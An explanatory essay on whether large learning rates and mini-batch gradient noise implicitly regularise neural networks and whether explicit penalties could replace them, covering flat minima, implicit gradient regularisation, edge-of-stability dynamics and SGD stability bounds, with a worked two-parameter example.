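# Do large learning rates and gradient noise regularise neural networks, and should explicit penalties replace them?

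## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks have far more parameters than this requires, so many settings match the examples equally well, but only some of them also do well on new data. A common view is that two features of the usual training algorithm, its large steps and its random sampling of examples, steer it towards those settings. A further view is that if this steering helps, engineers should build its effect explicitly into the quantity that training minimises, and use the algorithm only to minimise that quantity.

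### Steps and noise

The training loss L(θ) is the average error over the N training examples. Here θ stands for all the parameters together. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent (GD) goes the opposite way, by repeating the update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. When η is tiny, the parameters follow a smooth path downhill, but when it is large, a single step may carry them across a valley and onto the opposite slope.

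Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over all N training examples for every update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the average gradient over a mini-batch of B examples drawn at random, where B is the batch size. Gradient noise is the error in this estimate, the mini-batch gradient minus the full one, and it averages to zero over random draws. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) showed in *Train longer, generalize better* that the covariance of this noise, which describes how widely it spreads in each direction, is proportional to 1/B − 1/N. The noise shrinks as the batch grows and vanishes at B = N, which is full-batch training. Since each update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η, the random part of a step has a covariance of roughly η²/B times a factor that depends on the examples, when B is much smaller than N.

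### Regularisation and plain optimisation

Generalisation is performance on data not used in training, usually measured as the share of correct answers on a test set. A low training loss does not guarantee good generalisation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that weights can fit every training example and still do no better than random guessing on the test set. This rarely happens, which puzzled researchers. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) describes two-layer networks of growing size, trained on small sets of images without any penalty. Test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond the size needed to reach zero training error, even though the vast majority of the available solutions with zero training error would have overfitted badly. The paper suggests that this happened because the optimisation itself introduces some regularisation.

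An explicit regulariser is a term R(θ) that engineers add to the loss L(θ), so that training minimises L(θ) + R(θ). A familiar example is a multiple of the squared length of θ, which favours small weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formally defines implicit regularisation as a preference over solutions that comes from the training algorithm, the starting point, the parameterisation and the training path, with no penalty in the objective. It adds that such a preference need not improve generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses "regularisation" only for methods that give up some fit to the data, and calls a preference among perfectly fitting solutions an implicit inductive bias. The rest of this discussion uses the word in its wider, more common sense.

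Linear regression with more features than examples is perhaps the simplest case of implicit regularisation. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest one. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the data vectors, so the weights stay in the space those vectors span, and the only exact fit in that space is the shortest. This holds for any learning rate small enough to converge, with mini-batches or the full batch. Implicit regularisation therefore does not require large steps or noise. The dispute is about what they add in neural networks, where the loss is more complicated.

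A learning rate can also raise test accuracy simply by lowering the training loss further in the time available, which is optimisation rather than regularisation. A setting therefore counts as regularising only if it changes test performance at equal training loss. Few experiments match the losses exactly, but some come close enough to be informative. *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference* (Grosse, 2022), a lecture at the University of Toronto, shows results for an image classifier in which the learning rate with the best test accuracy was larger than the one with the best training accuracy. The training losses differ, but the larger rate gave lower training accuracy, so a better fit to the training data does not explain its higher test accuracy.

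### A model with two parameters

Most of the mechanisms in this debate already appear in a model with two parameters a and b and the loss

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss can describe a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and that should return the input unchanged. Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) analyses the same loss without the factor ½, and *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) treats the wider family of losses that depend only on the product of two parameters.

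The minima differ in curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and at a minimum of this model its rows are (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues give the curvature in two perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue is 0 along the curve, where the loss does not change, and a² + b² straight across the valley. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, so it equals 2 at (1, 1) and about 9.1 at (3, 1/3). Moving 0.1 across the valley raises the loss by about 0.01 at the first point and about 0.046 at the second.

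The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, equals the largest eigenvalue here because the other eigenvalue is zero. In larger models the two measures can disagree about which minima are flat. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) describes a case in which the minima that are flattest by a scaled version of the trace have balanced factors, but those that are flattest by the largest eigenvalue need not. Anyone making a claim about flatness should therefore state which measure they are using. Below, sharpness means the largest eigenvalue unless the trace is named.

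Ginsburg shows that when gradient descent runs on this loss without noise and with infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the starting point alone determines the endpoint. From (2, 0), the path reaches zero loss near (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is 4.47. With a finite step size η, each update multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², which is slightly below one as long as the loss is above zero and the steps are moderate. With η = 0.4, gradient descent from the same start also reaches zero loss, but near (1.83, 0.55), where the sharpness is about 3.65.

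Every minimum on the curve computes the same function. The model can therefore show how an algorithm selects among minima, but not that the selection improves predictions.

### Where the dispute began

The idea that flat minima generalise better predates the idea that noise finds them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for it from description length in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, the conference forerunner of their 1997 article *Flat Minima*. A network at a flat minimum works with rough weight values, while one at a sharp minimum needs its weights specified to many digits. A flat minimum therefore takes fewer bits to describe and should overfit less, on the principle that shorter descriptions of the data generalise better.

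Their method was an explicit regulariser, and their argument did not involve random sampling of examples. They defined a box around a solution within which the error stays tolerable, and let B be the number of bits needed to specify the weights to that precision (not the batch size). Gradient descent then minimised E + λB, where E is the training error and λ sets how much B counts. In ten paired runs on a noisy classification task with 200 training examples, ordinary training's misclassification rate was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above the unavoidable minimum, while the new method's was at most 0.25 points above it.

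Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) made gradient noise central to the dispute with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was nearly the same for both batch sizes, at 98% or more. Test accuracy was lower with large batches for all six networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The largest drop, from 63.1% to 57.8%, was for the deeper of the two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

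Analysing the Hessian of such a network would have taken too much computation, so Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and used the relative rise in loss as their measure of sharpness. For that network, sharpness was about 13 with small batches and 422 with large ones. They proposed that gradient noise pushes the parameters out of sharp valleys until they reach one flat enough for them to stay in, and that large batches produce too little noise to do this.

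The evidence was a correlation, though, and a result in the paper's appendix fits the explanation less well. When the researchers enlarged the training set with shifted, rotated and mirrored images, large batches came close to small ones or overtook them in test accuracy, but the large-batch solutions stayed sharp. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, one network reached 90.3% with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The large-batch solution had a measured sharpness of 469, compared with about 9 for the small-batch solution trained without the extra images.

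Hoffer and colleagues replied that large batches generalise worse because they mean fewer updates over a fixed number of passes through the data, not because of batch size itself. They also found that generalisation can keep improving at a high learning rate long after the visible error curves flatten, so ending a run when the loss stops improving may be too early. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for the Wide ResNet) and added three changes cumulatively: a learning rate that grows with the square root of the batch size, a modified batch normalisation, and enough extra passes to equalise the number of updates. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch, and the modified form takes those statistics from small sub-batches. Validation accuracy, measured on images held out from training, changed as follows.

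| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | + larger learning rate | + sub-batch statistics | + equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that other groups soon trained on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy. Large batches therefore do not always reduce accuracy. Noise may still matter, though, because the reply removed their disadvantage partly by restoring the noise that they lacked under the original hypothesis. The square-root rule was chosen because it holds η²/B constant, which returns the randomness of each step to its small-batch level,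 and the sub-batch statistics bring back another source of noise.

### The argument in four premises

The case for replacing these side effects with a penalty has four premises.

1. Step size and gradient noise change which solution training reaches.
2. They favour solutions with a property that one can name, such as flatness.
3. That property is why the network generalises.
4. An explicit term in the loss can produce the same effect.

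The conclusion is that engineers should put every preference among solutions into the objective and judge an optimiser only by how well it minimises that objective. Tengyu Ma of Stanford University made a similar proposal in a talk on explicit regularisers, under the heading of separating optimisation from statistics.

The first premise is now widely accepted. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) assumes as background that learning rate, batch size and sampling scheme can all influence where training converges. The third premise is much more open to dispute. Someone can accept that small batches lead to flat minima and still think that flatness merely accompanies whatever makes the network generalise, in which case a penalty on sharpness would produce flatness without the cause of generalisation.

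Rudoler, Tan and colleagues state the fourth premise precisely in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026). It requires a function R such that minimising L + R gives the same result as running the implicitly biased procedure on the loss L alone. Nothing guarantees that a manageable R exists, and they note that rigorous analysis of implicit regularisation mostly covers simple settings. Even if R reproduced the implicit effect exactly, there would still be the question of how much computation it adds, since the implicit effect needs none beyond the training run itself.

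The first premise names two causes, but the learning rate can have an effect without gradient noise. Full-batch training has no gradient noise at any learning rate, yet the step size still determined where it ended in the two-parameter model. Gan proves a stronger effect on similar losses, where noise-free descent that starts near a minimum slightly too sharp for its step size moves away and settles at a flatter one. In practice, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, matched SGD on CIFAR-10 with full-batch training, using an added penalty and other changes.

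Noise is harder to isolate from step size. Over a fixed distance of travel (η times the number of updates), the accumulated variance of the noise is proportional to η/B, so the noise averages out when the learning rate is very small. Raising η under SGD therefore increases both the step size and the noise, and any resulting gain in test accuracy could be due to either.

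## The gradient penalty that a finite step size adds

In the two-parameter model, a larger learning rate led to a flatter minimum without any noise. Backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations, gives a formula for this effect. The technique is to find a path, slightly different from the intended one, that a numerical method's steps follow more closely. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2021) applied it to gradient descent and found that this path runs downhill on a modified loss, which is the original loss plus a penalty on large gradients.

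### Deriving the penalty

With infinitely small steps, the parameters follow the continuous path dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), known as gradient flow. A gradient descent step of size η corresponds to a time η along this path. The step uses the slope at its starting point throughout, while the flow keeps adjusting to the slope wherever it is. The aim is to find a correction f such that the flow

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) + ηf(θ)

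arrives, after time η, where the real step lands. Write H for the Hessian of L.

1. The position after time η is θ + ηθ′ + (η²/2)θ″, plus terms of order η³, where the primes denote derivatives with respect to time.
2. The first derivative is the flow itself, so θ′ = −∇L + ηf.
3. By the chain rule, the second derivative is θ″ = −Hθ′ = H∇L, plus terms of order η.
4. Substituting both gives θ − η∇L + η²(f + ½H∇L), plus terms of order η³.
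5. The real step lands at θ − η∇L, so the bracket must be zero and f = −½H∇L.
6. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so f = −¼∇‖∇L‖².

The corrected flow is therefore gradient flow on the modified loss

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

After one step it differs from gradient descent by an amount of order η³, compared with η² for the uncorrected flow.

We can check the correction on the loss L = ½hx², with curvature h = 10 and step size η = 0.05. The gradient is 10x, so one gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Gradient flow on L multiplies x by e^(−0.5), or about 0.607, in the same time. The modified loss is 5x² + 1.25x², with gradient 12.5x, so its flow multiplies x by e^(−0.625), or about 0.535. The correction therefore removes about two thirds of the error between the flow and the step.

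Each step of gradient descent goes exactly along −∇L, and the penalty appears only when one compares the steps with a continuous path. Rudoler and colleagues therefore had to measure the steps against gradient flow rather than against −η∇L when they used the effect to test their method of estimating implicit regularisation. They compared the coefficient estimated from the steps with Barrett and Dherin's formula, and also reproduced the finding that stronger implicit penalties go with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy.

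### The version for mini-batches

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to SGD by treating a whole epoch at once. An epoch is one pass through the training data and takes m = N/B steps. Let L_k be the loss on mini-batch k and H_k its Hessian.

To first order, the m steps add up to −mη∇L, the same as one large full-batch step. To second order, there is also a term η²H_j∇L_k for every pair in which batch k comes before batch j, because the step on k moves the point at which the algorithm computes j's gradient. Batch k comes first in half of all possible orders, so the average over orders contains half of every pair with j ≠ k. Gradient flow on L over the same time mη contains half of every pair, including those with j = k. SGD therefore differs from the flow by −(η²/2) Σ H_k∇L_k, which equals −(η²/4)∇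 Σ‖∇L_k‖². Dividing by the elapsed time mη gives the modified loss

L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖².

The penalty is now η/4 times the average squared length of the mini-batch gradients. An average of squares is the square of the average plus a variance, so the modified loss can also be written as

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖².

The middle term is the gradient descent penalty, and the last is large where the mini-batches disagree. Averaged over random divisions of the data into batches, the last term equals

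(η/4B) × (N − B)/(N − 1) × Γ,

where Γ is the variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all parameters. It is zero for full-batch training and grows roughly as η/B when batches are small. If it dominates, different batch sizes should regularise equally as long as η/B stays constant. Smith and colleagues did find similar test accuracies at constant η/B, provided the batches were not too large. Under the square-root rule of Hoffer and colleagues, by contrast, this penalty shrinks as the batch grows.

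The result describes the average over batch orders, not a single run, and assumes that each example appears exactly once per epoch. Under this sampling, the errors of the mini-batch gradients cancel to first order by the end of the epoch, so the remaining noise is mostly the second-order effect of batch order. The derivation also ignores terms of order (mη)³, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 1,560 batches of 32, so at the best learning rate in their main experiment, 2⁻⁶, mη is about 24. The derivation cannot guarantee the formula at such values, so the evidence for it there comes from experiments.

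The variance term had appeared earlier in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, a 2018 workshop paper posted more widely in 2021 (Roberts, 2021). Roberts compared two steps, each on half of the data, with two full-batch steps, and his result agrees with the formula above for m = 2. He concluded that gradient noise makes the parameters drift in a preferred direction as well as spread out at random.

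Roberts's calculation also suggests why this drift might help on new data. Let G be the average gradient over the whole data distribution and V the variance of single-example gradients. A full-batch step lowers the loss on new data by about η‖G‖² on average, but it lowers the training loss by η‖G‖² + ηV/N, because the same examples are used to compute the gradient and measure the loss. Each step therefore widens the gap between test and training loss by ηV/N. The extra penalty from the two half-batches is a quarter of this amount, so SGD tends to avoid regions where the gap would widen quickly. The argument is weaker late in training because it treats the training gradients as typical of new data. Roberts points out that the two sets of gradients become less alike as a network overfits, which adds another term to the gap. He reported no experiments, but he proposed adding the penalty to the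 loss so that engineers could use larger batches or even the full batch.

### Where the penalty can act

In the two-parameter model the gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), so its squared length is 2L(a² + b²) and the modified loss is

L × [1 + (η/2)(a² + b²)].

Barrett and Dherin analysed the same model. The bracket grows with a² + b², which at a minimum equals the sharpness, so the corrected flow bends towards flatter minima. To leading order in η, a² − b² shrinks at the same rate under the corrected flow as under gradient descent. From (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the plain flow ends at a sharpness of 4.47, the corrected flow at 4.44 and gradient descent at 4.42.

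The factor L makes the penalty zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so all the minima stay equally good under the modified loss, and the penalty stops moving the parameters once they reach a minimum. This holds for any loss, because the full gradient is zero at every minimum. The gradient descent penalty can therefore influence the outcome only by changing the path the parameters take to a minimum. Barrett and Dherin also prove that every local minimum of the original loss is a local minimum of the modified loss, so the penalty does not help gradient descent escape. In the account of Keskar and colleagues, by contrast, noise drives the parameters out of sharp valleys.

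The SGD penalty can be nonzero at a minimum only if individual examples still have nonzero gradients there. Suppose the two-parameter model has two training examples with the same input, one with target 1.1 and the other with target 0.9. The average loss is still lowest on ab = 1, where the two gradients are −0.1(b, a) and 0.1(b, a), which cancel when averaged. With one example per batch, the penalty on the curve is (η/4) × 0.01 × (a² + b²), which is smallest at (1, 1). On average, SGD then keeps moving along the valley towards its flattest point. A network that fits every example exactly has no such gradients unless something keeps creating them. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues did this in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) by adding fresh random errors to the labels at every step.

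### Experiments with the penalty in the loss

Barrett and Dherin trained networks of various widths on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared only networks that fitted the training set perfectly, measuring each when its test accuracy peaked. Networks trained at larger learning rates had smaller gradients, a flatter loss surface around them and higher test accuracy. Because the learning rate affects more than the penalty, they also added the penalty directly to the loss. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, by more than 12% on CIFAR-10. They present the run as an initial demonstration, and a gain this large may be due as much to a weak baseline as to the penalty.

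An explicit penalty can also be stronger than any implicit one. In the two-parameter model, Barrett and Dherin took tiny steps but added a penalty as strong as the one a learning rate of 1 would imply. Starting from the same point, gradient descent with that learning rate would have diverged, but the penalised run reached the flattest part of the valley.

Smith and colleagues compared the implicit and explicit forms of the penalty more closely. They trained a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, constant learning rates and neither momentum nor batch normalisation. One set of runs used the ordinary loss at various learning rates. The other fixed the learning rate at 2⁻⁹ and added (λ/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖² to the loss, with various values of λ. If the penalty explains the benefit of large steps, changing λ should have a similar effect to changing the learning rate.

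The explicit penalty largely closed the gap in test accuracy between small and large learning rates, and the best λ and the best learning rate were both 2⁻⁶. Without the penalty, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶, 16 times the rate at which training accuracy was highest (2⁻¹⁰). With λ = 2⁻⁶, both were highest at 2⁻⁸. Large learning rates and large penalties also led to similar values of the original training loss, which makes it unlikely that the gain came from better optimisation.

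The match was less exact for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The best learning rate was 2⁻⁵, but the best λ was 2⁻², eight times as large. A λ of 2⁻⁴ gave about the same test accuracy as the best learning rate, and 2⁻² gave higher accuracy. The penalty reproduced the benefit of large steps in both cases, although the theory predicted the right coefficient in only one. Differentiating the penalty typically made training 5 to 10 times slower, so the researchers used a small network.

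Smith and colleagues also tested whether the benefit comes from randomness or from the finite size of the steps. They replaced each SGD step of size η with n steps of size η/n on the same mini-batch. To first order, this leaves the random motion unchanged but divides the predicted penalty by n. With the learning rate tuned separately for each n, the test accuracy of a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% at n = 1 to 88.8% at n = 16, even though training with n = 16 made 16 times as many updates in the same number of epochs. For this network, random motion without large individual steps was not enough to reach the higher accuracy. Mini-batches still matter, because the variance of their gradients is part of the penalty that large steps create.

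### Steps near the stability limit

The penalty is only the first correction in a series of powers of η. For the quadratic loss, the complete series is known, and it converges only if the curvature h is below 1/η, half the limit of 2/η above which gradient descent diverges. The table shows how one step of each kind changes x when h = 10.

| η | ηh | Real step | Plain flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
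| 0.05 | 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 0.607 | × 0.535 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | × −0.5 | × 0.223 | × 0.072 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | × −1.5 | × 0.082 | × 0.004 |

In the second row, gradient descent jumps across the minimum at every step but still converges, and in the third it diverges. Both flows approach the minimum smoothly in every row, and the corrected flow converges faster even as gradient descent becomes unstable. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, explain that neither flow can cross a minimum because both stop wherever the gradient is zero. In neural networks, they found that the corrected flow describes gradient descent better than the plain one but still differs from it substantially.

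The two-parameter model has the same problem at the learning rate of 0.4 used earlier, where η times the sharpness is about 1.8. Starting from (2, 0), the corrected flow ends at a sharpness of 4.37, while gradient descent reaches 3.65. The penalty accounts for only about an eighth of the flattening.

Rosca and colleagues proposed another flow that reproduces gradient descent exactly on quadratic losses, including the jumps and the divergence. To do this, it lets the parameters become complex once the curvature exceeds 1/η, and its direction is then not always the gradient of a real-valued loss. This is a problem for the fourth premise of the case for replacement, which needs an ordinary penalty that an engineer can add to the loss. Smith and colleagues also left open whether oscillations at large learning rates contribute to the benefit of SGD.

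### Momentum and Adam

Most large networks are trained with optimisers that have memory, meaning that each update also depends on earlier gradients. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) calculate what this memory adds in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*. For SGD with momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients and shrinks it by a factor β at each step, memory adds a penalty of ηβ/(2(1 − β)²) times ‖∇L‖². At the common setting β = 0.9, the coefficient is 45η. The finite steps themselves contribute about 2.5η, because momentum makes the effective learning rate ten times larger. There is also a variance term, which again grows as batches shrink.

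Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, behaves differently. It divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, with memory set by β₁ for the first average and β₂ for the second. In full-batch training its memory term is proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. At the default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this factor is 9 − 999 = −990. The negative sign means that full-batch Adam's memory favours larger gradients, which the paper links to sharper regions.

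Mini-batch noise adds terms that can counteract this. Cattaneo and Shigida predict that, with β₁ fixed at 0.9, raising β₂ pushes training towards sharper regions when batches are large but towards flatter ones when they are small. The effect reverses near a batch size of 2Γ/‖∇L‖², where Γ is the gradient variance and ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. Broadly as predicted, larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation score of a small language model trained for many epochs on the text collection WikiText-2 when batches were small, and the trend gradually reversed as batches grew. The same reversal appeared in a 280-million-parameter Llama 3 model trained on about 25 billion tokens without repetition. The theory drops several terms and predicts only the direction of the effect, but it shows that an optimiser's implicit bias can change sign with its settings, so the penalty derived for SGD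 does not simply carry over to Adam.

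## The limit a large step sets on sharpness

The gradient penalty describes gradient descent poorly once the curvature comes near 2/η, where η is the step size. In that range the step size limits sharpness more directly, because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, even without gradient noise.

### Why sharp minima are unstable

On the quadratic loss L = ½hx² used earlier, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1 and x moves further from the minimum at every step. A quadratic loss with several parameters splits into independent directions, the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Each direction behaves like the one-parameter case, with its own curvature as h.

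In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the two coordinates by −0.8 and 0.91, and both shrink. At η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so the steep coordinate grows about sixfold in ten steps while the shallow one still shrinks. One direction that is too steep makes the whole run diverge, so the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue and not to the trace.

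Most smooth losses are nearly quadratic close to a minimum, so the same condition determines whether gradient descent can stay there. In the two-parameter model, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², and the limit at a learning rate of 0.4 is 5. Since b = 1/a at a minimum, the stable minima satisfy a² + 1/a² < 5, which means |a| is between about 0.46 and 2.19. The minimum at (3, 1/3) has a sharpness of 9.1. Near it, each step multiplies the distance across the valley by about −2.6, so training can end there only by landing on it exactly. At a learning rate of 0.2, the limit is 10 and the same minimum is stable.

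The limit does not explain all the flattening in this model. From (2, 0), even infinitely small steps lead to a minimum with sharpness below the limit of 5, yet gradient descent with η = 0.4 reached a flatter one.

### Training raises sharpness to the limit

The limit matters because, as Cohen and colleagues found, networks usually do not end up at flat minima without it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full batch and square loss (the average squared difference between outputs and targets). At a learning rate of η = 2/600, too small for the limit to matter, sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening.

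At η = 0.01, sharpness rose until it reached the limit of 200. The parameters then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the oscillations grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But the run did not diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which sharpness hovered just above 200 and the loss kept falling over the long term, with many short rises.

A further run provides evidence that the step size had been holding the sharpness down. The researchers trained at η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then cut the learning rate to 2/300. Sharpness began to rise again at once and stopped near the new limit of 300.

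The same pattern appeared in eleven small architectures, in a transformer trained on WikiText-2, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. In one of these classifiers, a VGG network with batch normalisation, training with infinitely small steps raised the sharpness from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training finished in 329 steps. For such networks, full-batch training at any practical learning rate reaches the edge of stability.

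Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness typically drops at the end of training as the network's predictions become more confident. Momentum in its standard form raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η at β = 0.9.

### How the swings lower sharpness

On a quadratic loss these swings would grow for ever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why they stop by including the next term in the expansion of the loss, which describes how curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the parameters lie a distance x from their average path, along the steepest direction u, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient there is approximately

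∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The second term causes the swings, but it changes sign with x, so it largely cancels over successive steps. The third term contains x² and always has the same sign, so every step also moves the parameters by −½ηx²∇S. This is a gradient descent step on the sharpness, and it gets longer as the swings get wider.

To follow the two effects together, let y be the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let p = −∇L·∇S measure how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let q = ‖∇S‖². One step then changes x and y roughly as follows:

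x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(p − ½qx²)

These equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, sharpness rises steadily and passes the limit.
2. Once y is positive, the swings grow exponentially.
3. When x² exceeds 2p/q, sharpness starts to fall.
4. After sharpness drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again.

Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation. They conclude that gradient descent approximately minimises L subject to the constraint S ≤ 2/η. Their full equations closely tracked the loss and sharpness of two small image classifiers and a small transformer. The theory assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one direction has reached the limit, and its guarantees hold for only a limited number of steps.

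### Starting above the limit

Sharpness can also exceed 2/η from the first step. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analysed this case in a two-layer linear network trained on one example with target 0. With a single hidden unit, the output is f = ab. Writing λ for a² + b², the exact updates are

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²)f

λ → λ − ηf²(4 − ηλ).

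If η is between 2/λ and 4/λ at the start, which Lewkowycz and colleagues call the catapult phase, a small output grows while λ falls. As the output grows, λ falls faster, until it is below 2/η and the loss can converge to zero. If η is above 4/λ at the start, the output and λ both grow and training diverges.

The original two-parameter model, with target 1, behaves the same way. When η = 0.4 and the run starts at (3, 0.34), just beside the unstable minimum at (3, 1/3), the loss climbs from 0.0002 to about 7.6 in six steps. Two steps later it is below 0.002, and the run settles near (−0.84, −1.19), where the sharpness is about 2.1.

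This endpoint is far below the limit of 5, whereas the networks of Cohen and colleagues stayed close to their limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same contrast between deep networks, which finish just below 2/η, and matrix factorisation and other simple models, which often finish further below it. One jump can land anywhere in the stable region, while progressive sharpening keeps bringing a network back to the region's boundary.

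Lewkowycz and colleagues also found catapults in practical networks, including a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The initial rise in loss lasted fewer than ten steps. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, could train at learning rates up to about 12/λ rather than 4/λ, where λ is a measure of initial curvature close to the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in wide networks. Most of these experiments used mini-batches, but the derivation does not include noise.

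### The averaged path

The swings are hard to predict one by one, but their average effect is simpler. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average the path over time. The term that changes sign then disappears, which leaves the flow

dθ/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x². Below the limit σ² is zero, and this is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness constant, and it is 2p/q, the balance point of the self-stabilisation cycle. The parameters therefore follow −∇L with the part that would raise the sharpness removed. A more general version of the flow covers any number of directions at the limit.

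One test used a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built on the transformer architecture, trained on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. Its largest eigenvalue reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and its second largest did so at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the network's weights and predicted the size of their swings, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away. Adding the gradient penalty to gradient flow helped slightly while the largest eigenvalue was below the limit, but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the error arises. The central flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates and after large loss spikes, and its derivation is informal.

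In this description, η sets both the speed at which the parameters travel and the region they stay within, S ≤ 2/η. An explicit replacement for the limit on the region would be a constraint on sharpness. A penalty with a fixed coefficient would not reproduce this limit, because σ² changes along the path and is zero whenever the limit does not bind.

### A stricter limit for mini-batches

Gradient noise destabilises some minima where full-batch training could settle. In *The alignment property of SGD noise*, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) derive a stability condition for networks trained with square loss that fit every example exactly. The noise vanishes at such a minimum, but nearby its variance grows with the loss L. It is strongest in the directions of highest curvature, and its covariance for a single example is roughly 2L times the Hessian H.

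After one SGD step, the expected loss is the loss that the full-batch step would leave plus a contribution from the noise. With this covariance, the contribution is

(η²/B)‖H‖²L.

Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If η²‖H‖²/B is greater than one, the noise alone makes the expected loss grow at every step. A stable minimum must therefore satisfy

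‖H‖ ≤ √B/η.

The exact theorem replaces B with B/μ₀, where μ₀ measures how closely the noise follows the assumed pattern. Wu and colleagues measured values of μ₀ close to 1 in convolutional networks across a wide range of sizes.

For a batch of one, the condition is ‖H‖ ≤ 1/η. Since the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed ‖H‖, this at least halves the sharpness that full-batch training allows. For a batch of 64, the bound is 8/η, which is larger than 2/η but applies to all the eigenvalues together. The 2/η limit still holds, and the two conditions together allow at most B/4 eigenvalues to equal 2/η, or 16 in this case, whereas the full-batch condition alone would allow all of them to. Small batches therefore limit how many steep directions a minimum can have, as well as how steep the steepest one is.

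The square-root rule of Hoffer and colleagues leaves this bound unchanged, although it does not preserve the variance penalty.

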